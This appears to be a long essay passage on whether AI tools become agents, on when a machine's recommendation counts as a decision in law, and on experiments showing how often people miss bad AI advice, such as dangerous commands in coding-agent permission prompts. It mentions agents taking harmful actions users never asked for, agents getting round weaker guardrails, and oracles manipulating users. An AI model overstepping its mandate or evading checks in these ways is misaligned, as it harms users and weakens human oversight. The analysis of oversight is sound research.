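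That doubt is reasonable, because the loop does not supply everything an agent needs. Somebody has to connect it to a bank account, a steering wheel or a company's files. The answers also have to be reliable enough for later steps to depend on. Most people would be pleased with an adviser that is right 95% of the time, but it would complete a 20-step task in which any error is fatal only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it would complete the task 82% of the time. The same loop can therefore go from useless to useful when the model inside it gets slightly better.

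Today's language-model agents work in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe how a program can put a goal into the model's input text, treat the model's output as an action, and then repeat. With a route planner, the driver carries out the recommended action and the car's new position supplies the new data. A driver who follows every instruction without checking it does the same job as the code that carries out the model's output.

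### Why people add the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that people will keep turning tools into agents. One of his reasons is economic. He says people would rather be driven somewhere than get good advice about how to drive there.

A person who approves each action also limits the speed of the whole process. If that person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

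The pressure to drop the human check grows as the software gets faster. If a program takes 50 minutes to draft a report and a person takes 10 to check it, dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times as fast, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once the program takes one minute, dropping the check makes the job 11 times as fast.

The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so it's much easier to tell when a chess player has become a burden than when a loan officer has.

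His other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data and computations. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it tests random temperatures, it needs about a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it picks each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs ten. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

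Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. His tool treats its data as fixed, but it can recommend collecting more, and people can approve the request. With enough experience, they could stop reviewing particular kinds of request. Approving each request would work for ten temperature tests, but nobody could approve AlphaGo's practice games one at a time.

But nobody needed to, because the practice games took place inside a computer. Gwern counts many things as actions, including which parts of an image a network examines closely, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and which experiments it runs. Of these, only the experiments need to involve the outside world. His argument about learning makes a good case that capable systems will make many choices internally, but a weaker case that they need power over anything a person might want to command.

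Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and just report, so the best agent must at least match the best tool. As he acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is also only about performance. If an agent can do everything a tool can and more, it also has more ways to do harm.

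### What reaches a present-day route planner

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. Google tests variations of its products on users and tunes them for traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers' responses become new data. He suggests that Google Maps, taken as a whole, is a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. This seems to me to describe the company better than the program that calculates a route, but it is a fair warning that the program follows commands from Google, its operator, whose aims can differ from the driver's.

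A route planner can also do damage while giving each driver what he asked for. Suppose 4,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning by one of two roads. Both roads have a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern road and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each road, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

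Then a route planner finds a side street that links the two roads halfway along and takes almost no time. The fastest route for any single driver now uses both narrow stretches. Once all 4,000 drivers take it, the trip takes each of them 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who rejects the advice and stays on one of the old roads needs 85.

Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, and according to Gwern, people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse in this way, especially in Los Angeles. Every driver in the example can refuse the suggested route, which would add only five minutes to his trip. The standard is at fault because it counts each driver's own time and ignores his effect on the others.

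The other objections vary in how far they apply to software of this kind:

| Objection | Today's route planner | A far more capable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The search needs a standard | True, but the standard only ranks routes | The standard may also have to cover research and explanations |
| People cannot check the plan | A driver can see that a road is closed, but rarely knows whether the route is the fastest | Experts may be unable to tell a good plan from a disastrous one |
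| A wrong standard does damage | Yes, as with the side street | Yes, and the plans may be much bigger |
| The system misleads users to score better | Only if its score depends on their reactions | A serious possibility if it can predict people well |
| A loop turns it into an agent | Yes, in a car that can steer itself | Yes, with a much wider choice of actions |

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues share the Singularity Institute's fear of powerful agents, but their remedy is closer to Karnofsky's. They go further than he did. His tool recommends actions, whereas their proposed "Scientist AI" only estimates how likely statements are to be true. One part of it, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available observations. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct:

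P(answer) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given the data) × P(answer if that theory is true)

Suppose fish are dying in a river, and the data suggest a 0.7 probability that pollution is the cause and a 0.3 probability that disease is. Closing a factory would save the fish with probability 0.8 if the cause is pollution and 0.1 if it is disease. The system should give the overall probability that closing the factory would save the fish, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and not 0.8 just because pollution is the more likely cause.

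Given the theories and the data, there is only one right number, which is central to the safety argument. If that number is 0.59, the system must return it and cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, an ability to act and goal-directedness together, and their design keeps only intelligence in full. The system also keeps no memory between questions, and users can ask about an imagined world in which its answers have no influence.

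In *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised by Gwern, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, might manipulate people into asking easy questions or simplify the world to make it more predictable. Doing either would help only a system that gains from a good record over time.

But the Scientist AI is a research plan, and a real neural network would only approximate the right number. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to shrink the error, and they treat the remaining error as a problem for further research. They also concede Tallinn's point that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. The whole arrangement would then be an agent.

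Bengio and colleagues would address this by using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that a question, an answer or an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks anything above a set threshold. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system may get round it. Somebody also has to define harm and choose the threshold, so Yudkowsky's problem of the wrong standard returns, though perhaps in a milder form, since a guardrail only needs to recognise unacceptable actions, not find the best one. Bengio and colleagues add that laws and treaties will be needed as well as technical measures.

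### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many narrow systems could together do whatever a superintelligent agent could do. In this arrangement, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services", each system would do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. No single system would need broad goals of its own. Gwern lists the report in his further reading as an argument that narrow tools will prevail economically despite the advantages of agency.

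Developments since then only partly fit Drexler's picture. Companies sell AI as services for particular jobs, but many of those services run on the same few general-purpose models. Instructions and permissions often limit such a service to much less than the underlying model could do. A service that plans work and calls other services in a loop is also hard to distinguish from an agent. Drexler's approach is still useful in practice, because an operator can give even a very general model a bounded task with a fixed budget and an end.

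### What the spread of agents has settled

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as focused on building general-purpose agents, and agents that write software or operate a web browser have since become ordinary products. Their makers mostly built them by running a question-answering model in a loop, as Tallinn had said somebody would.

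Gwern's argument about learning has a more mixed record. Large language models acquired much of their breadth by predicting text from a fixed collection, which is closer to what Karnofsky described than to what Gwern did. Bengio and colleagues don't consider a model trained only in this way to be goal-directed. Developers then typically add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, and this tends to give it goals. Gwern has pointed out that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents convincingly after learning only to predict text. If so, the line between tools and agents is less sharp than he and Karnofsky first drew it.

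Karnofsky had already partly changed his mind by 2016. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks, but no longer thought so. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought tools had some potential. His 2012 view that AGI should by default be a tool now looks wrong as a forecast of what companies would choose to build.

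The popularity of agents is no evidence against Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, since people also buy risky products, such as fast cars. Karnofsky had also considered that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and concluded that the world would then need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents. The FDA's rules for clinical software tend to slow it, since one condition for a program to avoid regulation as a medical device is that the clinician can review its advice.

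Karnofsky's two steps can also still be separated in many of the new products. A coding agent that asks before it runs a command shows its chosen action and waits, which puts his second step back in the loop. Users can often turn these requests off, and the program then acts without asking, although what it can calculate hasn't changed.

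## When a recommendation counts as a decision

A person with the final say on a machine's recommendation may add nothing to it. If a loan officer rejects every applicant whose score falls below a cutoff, she signs the refusals, but anyone who knew the scores and the cutoff could have written them in advance. Step 2 of the everyday argument, that an output changes nothing until a person acts on it, still holds, but it doesn't settle who made the decision. Courts and regulators have had to settle that question because people have rights against decisions that they don't have against advice.

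### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It scores each person based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. Renting a flat or taking out a phone contract in Germany usually involves an enquiry to SCHUFA.

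A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, Nathan Genicot reports in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It would not disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also made the everyday argument that it only supplied information and its clients made the actual decisions.

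OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions:

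1. **There is a decision.** The regulation doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. **It is solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produces the score from personal data without a human.
3. **It affects the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

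The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, and no human had taken part in producing it. If the court had treated the bank's response to the score as the decision instead, SCHUFA could have pointed to the loan officer and denied that the process was solely automated. Under the court's test, a score counts as a decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

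The CJEU chose this reading partly to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The judgment did not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to put one's case and to contest the result. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA the authorisation it needed.

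### How strong is "strongly"?

*Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by the data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, called the judgment's premise questionable because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors besides the score. But the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what lenders do in practice, which a contract clause doesn't establish. Boardman and Lölfing's other criticism, that the test is hard to apply, is more convincing. The CJEU took "almost all cases" from the lower court and did not say how much less reliance would still count as strong. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring"*, likewise noted that the CJEU left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove that.

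Genicot added that the same credit score can be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but only advice at a bank that weighs it against other facts. The credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know whether a bank or a landlord will buy the score, or how the buyer will use it. One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. American law avoids the problem by making agencies disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for.

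The answer depends on how lenders use the score, which is awkward for SCHUFA. But I think the CJEU was right to accept this, because SCHUFA's formula alone doesn't show what a lender does with the score.

Later rulings have mostly concerned what a rejected person can find out. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on a phone company's refusal to give an Austrian woman a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check (case C-203/22). It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since restated the SCHUFA test for profiling in general.

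In Germany, the Bayreuth regional court went further in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), holding that people may learn which data went into a score and with what weight, despite trade-secret protection. A higher court in Dresden also ordered SCHUFA to reveal weights to four people. On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set that order aside because the Dresden judges had not checked whether the scores had been decisive for a contract. But it agreed that SCHUFA's explanations to the four in 2023 had been inadequate, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

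The Federal Court also answered part of Hoffmann's question about proof. People who want the explanation must show that the score was decisive, but they don't need the bank's files to do so. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company rejected the person around the same time, the court presumes the score was decisive, as dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) explains. Several other German courts had required more proof.

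In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig compares this presumption to lightning and thunder. She welcomes it because banks used to send rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA used to send them back. But she objects that people can now see how the score works only after it has hurt them.

A new German law on scoring took effect on November 20, 2026, but accounts of it differ. Reuters reported that SCHUFA must now explain its calculations whether or not anyone has suffered a disadvantage, while Hubrig expects the law to keep the requirement that the score be decisive. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that the draft did not provide the intended legal certainty. In March, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and that consumers can recalculate themselves. This makes a wrong entry easier to spot,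 but a bank can rely on the new score as heavily as on the old one.

### Advice that a clinician can check

The FDA takes a different approach to medical software. It has to classify a program before it can know how doctors will use it, so its guidance looks at what the program is intended for. Under the version of January 29, 2026, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier, decision support software stays outside the rules for medical devices only if it meets four criteria:

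1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

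Under the first criterion, a program that looks for tumours in scans is a device even if the radiologist can easily reject its findings, so this criterion has little to do with who decides. The fourth criterion is the closest to the SCHUFA test, since both concern how much a person relies on the machine.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for advanced kidney failure and the guidelines it follows, then shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria and whether any data were missing. A doctor who knows that the patient had a blood test elsewhere last week can then see that the software left it out, but OQ's bank had no comparable information.

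In 2022, the FDA took the third criterion to require a list of options, and treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. The requirement is understandable, since a doctor choosing from a list has to make some choice of her own. But the law firm Covington points out that makers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. In that case, adding worse treatments to the list hardly gives the doctor more freedom.

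The FDA has kept its reading of the law but does not intend to enforce it where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. So a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington notes that the agency did not explain how makers should determine when only one option is appropriate. The closest the agency comes to explaining this is an example in which all other diagnoses are "highly improbable".

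Software for urgent uses, such as the program that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours, still falls under the device rules. Software that suggests a course of care for back pain after an accident is also a device, though software that does so for chronic back pain need not be. The FDA argues that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag, gets worse when people have no time to consider other information.

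The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aviation paper from 2004. One aviation paper is thin support for a rule about hospitals, though many more experiments on automation bias have been done since. But the rule doesn't depend entirely on bias, because even a perfectly sceptical doctor needs time to check a recommendation. Covington's complaint that the FDA never defined "time-critical" seems harder to answer.

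The FDA's criteria can't establish that a doctor checks the software's recommendations. A tired doctor may accept all of them, even when the software provides a clear explanation and there is plenty of time to read it. The output could then be a decision under the SCHUFA test while remaining unregulated advice under the FDA's guidance.

### Preparatory tasks and token reviewers

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring and the selection of job applicants, and treats systems built for them as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must do one of four kinds of job:

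| Exempt job | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improving the result of work a human has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished letter |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Flagging that a teacher's grades depart from their usual pattern |
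| A task that prepares for an assessment | Translating the documents in a case file |

"Narrow" has a stricter meaning in the first row than in "narrow AI". A system that only estimates credit risk does a single task, but the task isn't procedural. It can't qualify as preparatory either, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A credit-scoring system that meets the Act's definition of an AI system is therefore high-risk even if a banker reads every file. The CJEU had similarly declined to treat SCHUFA's scoring as merely preparatory.

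The exemption still relies heavily on the maker, who assesses the system, documents the reasons and registers it. Some preparatory tasks also influence outcomes more than they appear to. For example, if a search tool puts the only helpful letter in a 400-page asylum file on the last page of its results, the official may never read it. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for the uses on this list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

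Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision in Britain counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

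In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that meaningful human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority and competence are necessary, but they don't seem sufficient to me. Suppose a loan officer has full authority and 20 years of experience, but must review 300 files in a three-hour morning. She has 36 seconds for each and will probably sign whatever the software suggests.

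### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have worked on the same problem under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

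The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it. One can test this by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the outcome changes. In the earlier example, the customer's score was low because of a hospital bill he has since paid. If he brings the receipt and the bank still refuses him, because the score is out of date and the loan officer is not allowed to override it, the system fails to track a reason that the bank itself would accept.

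The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do, its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The loan officer who signs a refusal doesn't know how the score works. The statistician who built the score knows how it works but not how each bank uses it. The manager who set the threshold at 600 may come closest to meeting the condition, if she understood how many good customers it would exclude.

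Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A fully automatic system could meet both if it corrected the score as soon as the bill was paid and a manager who understood the system answered for its results, while a system in which an officer approves every recommendation might meet neither. The two conditions explain better than the legal tests why a person's approval can be worthless. They also allow for systems such as Auto GCAS, which acts when the pilot can't.

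The theory is harder to use when people's reasons conflict. The bank may have a reason to refuse everyone with a history of unpaid bills, while the customer has a reason to want a closer look, and a system that tracks the bank's reason may ignore the customer's. The two conditions also come in degrees, and the theory gives no number at which control becomes meaningful.

### Measuring how far advice settles the outcome

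It would also help to put a number on "draws strongly". Suppose a bank's records show that its loan officers refuse 98% of applicants with low scores and 5% of those with high scores. The simplest measure of how much the outcome depends on the score is the difference, 93 percentage points. The difference would be about zero if officers ignored the score and anything connected with it, and 100 if they refused every low scorer and nobody else.

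Both percentages are needed. The finding in OQ's case, that a low score almost always leads to refusal, matches only the 98%. If a bank also refused 97% of high scorers, a low score would make hardly any difference.

But even a gap of 93 points shows only that scores and refusals are correlated. Unpaid debts and earlier defaults lower a person's score, and they also give a careful officer reason to refuse, so she might turn down nearly the same people without ever seeing a score. The German presumption has the same weakness, since a refusal soon after a score arrives may have another cause. It's a sensible rule for a lawsuit, where the customer can't see the bank's files, but a poor way to find out how the bank makes decisions.

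An experiment could separate the two explanations. The bank would calculate every score as usual but hide it from half of its officers, chosen at random, and distribute applications among all the officers at random. The two groups of officers would then see similar applicants, so a difference in their refusals would be due to the score. Here are two invented banks with identical records and very different results:

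| | Low scorers refused | High scorers refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either bank, score shown | 98% | 5% | 93 points |
| Bank A, score hidden | 94% | 7% | 87 points |
| Bank B, score hidden | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

At bank A, showing officers the score widens the gap in approval rates between high and low scorers by only 6 points, because they make much the same decisions without it. At bank B, it widens the gap by 83 points. When officers there can see the score, they refuse 58 more of every 100 low scorers and approve 25 more of every 100 high scorers. The score therefore determines most refusals at bank B, even though an officer signs them.

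The experiment could understate the score's influence, because officers who have worked with scores for years know what a low scorer looks like and may keep refusing such people from habit. It would also be useless at a bank whose software blocks low scorers automatically, since the officer's opinion doesn't affect the outcome in either group.

A bank that doesn't want to hide scores can compare applicants just below and just above its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 600. People who score 599 and 601 are nearly alike in everything the score measures, so if officers refuse 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the threshold is almost certainly the reason, provided that nothing else changes at 600. The bank can do this with its ordinary records, but the result doesn't apply to people who score far from the threshold, such as 450 or 750.

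A large effect isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the score may contain information that officers don't have, such as debts to other lenders. A conscientious officer would then change her mind often. Bank B's table would look the same whether its officers thought carefully about a reliable score or signed whatever they got. The two kinds of officer would behave differently only when the score is wrong.

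## How well people catch bad advice from machines

Researchers have to show people wrong advice and count how often they follow it to tell careful loan officers from those who sign whatever they get. These experiments also test step 3 of the everyday argument, that a person is free to reject the output. Participants are free to reject the advice, so the results measure how often they notice that they should.

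### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias includes two kinds of error. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software should not have recommended. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag. For example, if a pharmacy's program normally warns about dangerous drug combinations but its database lacks one, the pharmacist may hand over both drugs without checking them.

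The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

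Someone who rejects every recommendation never makes an error of commission (following wrong advice). A low rate of automation bias is therefore good only if the person also accepts correct advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission | Correct rejection |

Errors of omission have no place in this table, because the machine gives no advice to follow or reject.

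### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people answer a coding agent's requests for permission. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated command check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

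The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, only 6 more than the check blocked alone. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people, but it fits the idea that approving becomes a habit.

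Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the automated check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic also didn't give a false alarm rate for this test, and the catch rate is hard to judge without one, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

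Evidence from real work suggests the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't.

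People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second left the review to an AI model, and a third set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something.

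The 35 people who set rules faced 245 overreaching actions between them and let 148 through, about 60%. They had personally approved 133 of those 148 when the agent asked. The people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, 20 percentage points more than the rule-setters and at least as good as the AI reviewer's result.

One likely reason for the gap between 60% and 13.6% is that Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. The wording probably mattered too. Yan described what each action would do, whereas a coding agent typically shows the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with human review contributed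 to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

### Why approval rates mislead

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes so high a rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate can't show this by itself. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 1% of them are dangerous:

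| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones | about 14 of 100 | 0 | about 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 3% at random | about 3 of 100 | about 297 | 97% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who misses most of the dangerous requests differ by less than one percentage point. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate is nearly the worst, because almost everything he refuses is harmless. An approval rate of 97% could come from this reviewer or from a careful one whose agent makes a bad request 3% of the time.

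Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch mistakes, since a user may reject a good plan because she wants something else. The only way to find out what reviewers catch is to plant errors and count how many they notice. Airports do this with the staff who screen luggage, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

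### Cadets identifying aircraft

Researchers also plant errors to see whether some people are better at resisting them. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

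Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI system then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer. Kahn and colleagues looked for bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice.

With AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

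The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

Military training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. The public took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The two groups still handled advice differently after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

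Kahn and colleagues also reported that aversion was much more common than bias, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they counted aversion whenever the advice was right and the person didn't switch answers. The advice was right about half the time, so people were counted as averse in almost nine in ten of those trials. Most of them had probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

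### Doctors with AI advice

Experts using AI in their own field still follow some of its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

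On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But of 560 assisted estimates, 38 (7%) went from right to wrong in line with the AI's error, while 29 went from wrong to right in line with its advice. The experts therefore made smaller errors with AI, but not more correct decisions. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, which is common in this kind of estimate.

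For half of the images, the experts had only 10 seconds to answer. They went from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but with the countdown their wrong answers were further off, by an average of 28 percentage points rather than 19.

The benefit was clearer in an experiment with 46 dermatology physicians, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

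When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians who thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have been readier to see support in a source. Even so, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer looks like a serious hazard, because careful readers are supposed to check sources.

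### Why the results differ

The failure rates in these experiments run from 7% to 86%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the researchers divided by different things:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Went along with the error | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 86.4% | dangerous commands |
| Yan | People approving every action | about 40% | actions beyond the user's request |
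| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 35.4% | cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young adults | 18.2% | trials with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 8.3% | trials with wrong advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 7% | all assisted estimates, whether the AI was right or wrong |

The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues gave in to more than a third of the errors that could have misled them. Their 23 harmful changes would come to about 3% of all assisted answers, the denominator Rosbach and colleagues used for their pathologists. By that measure, the dermatologists would look more resistant than the pathologists.

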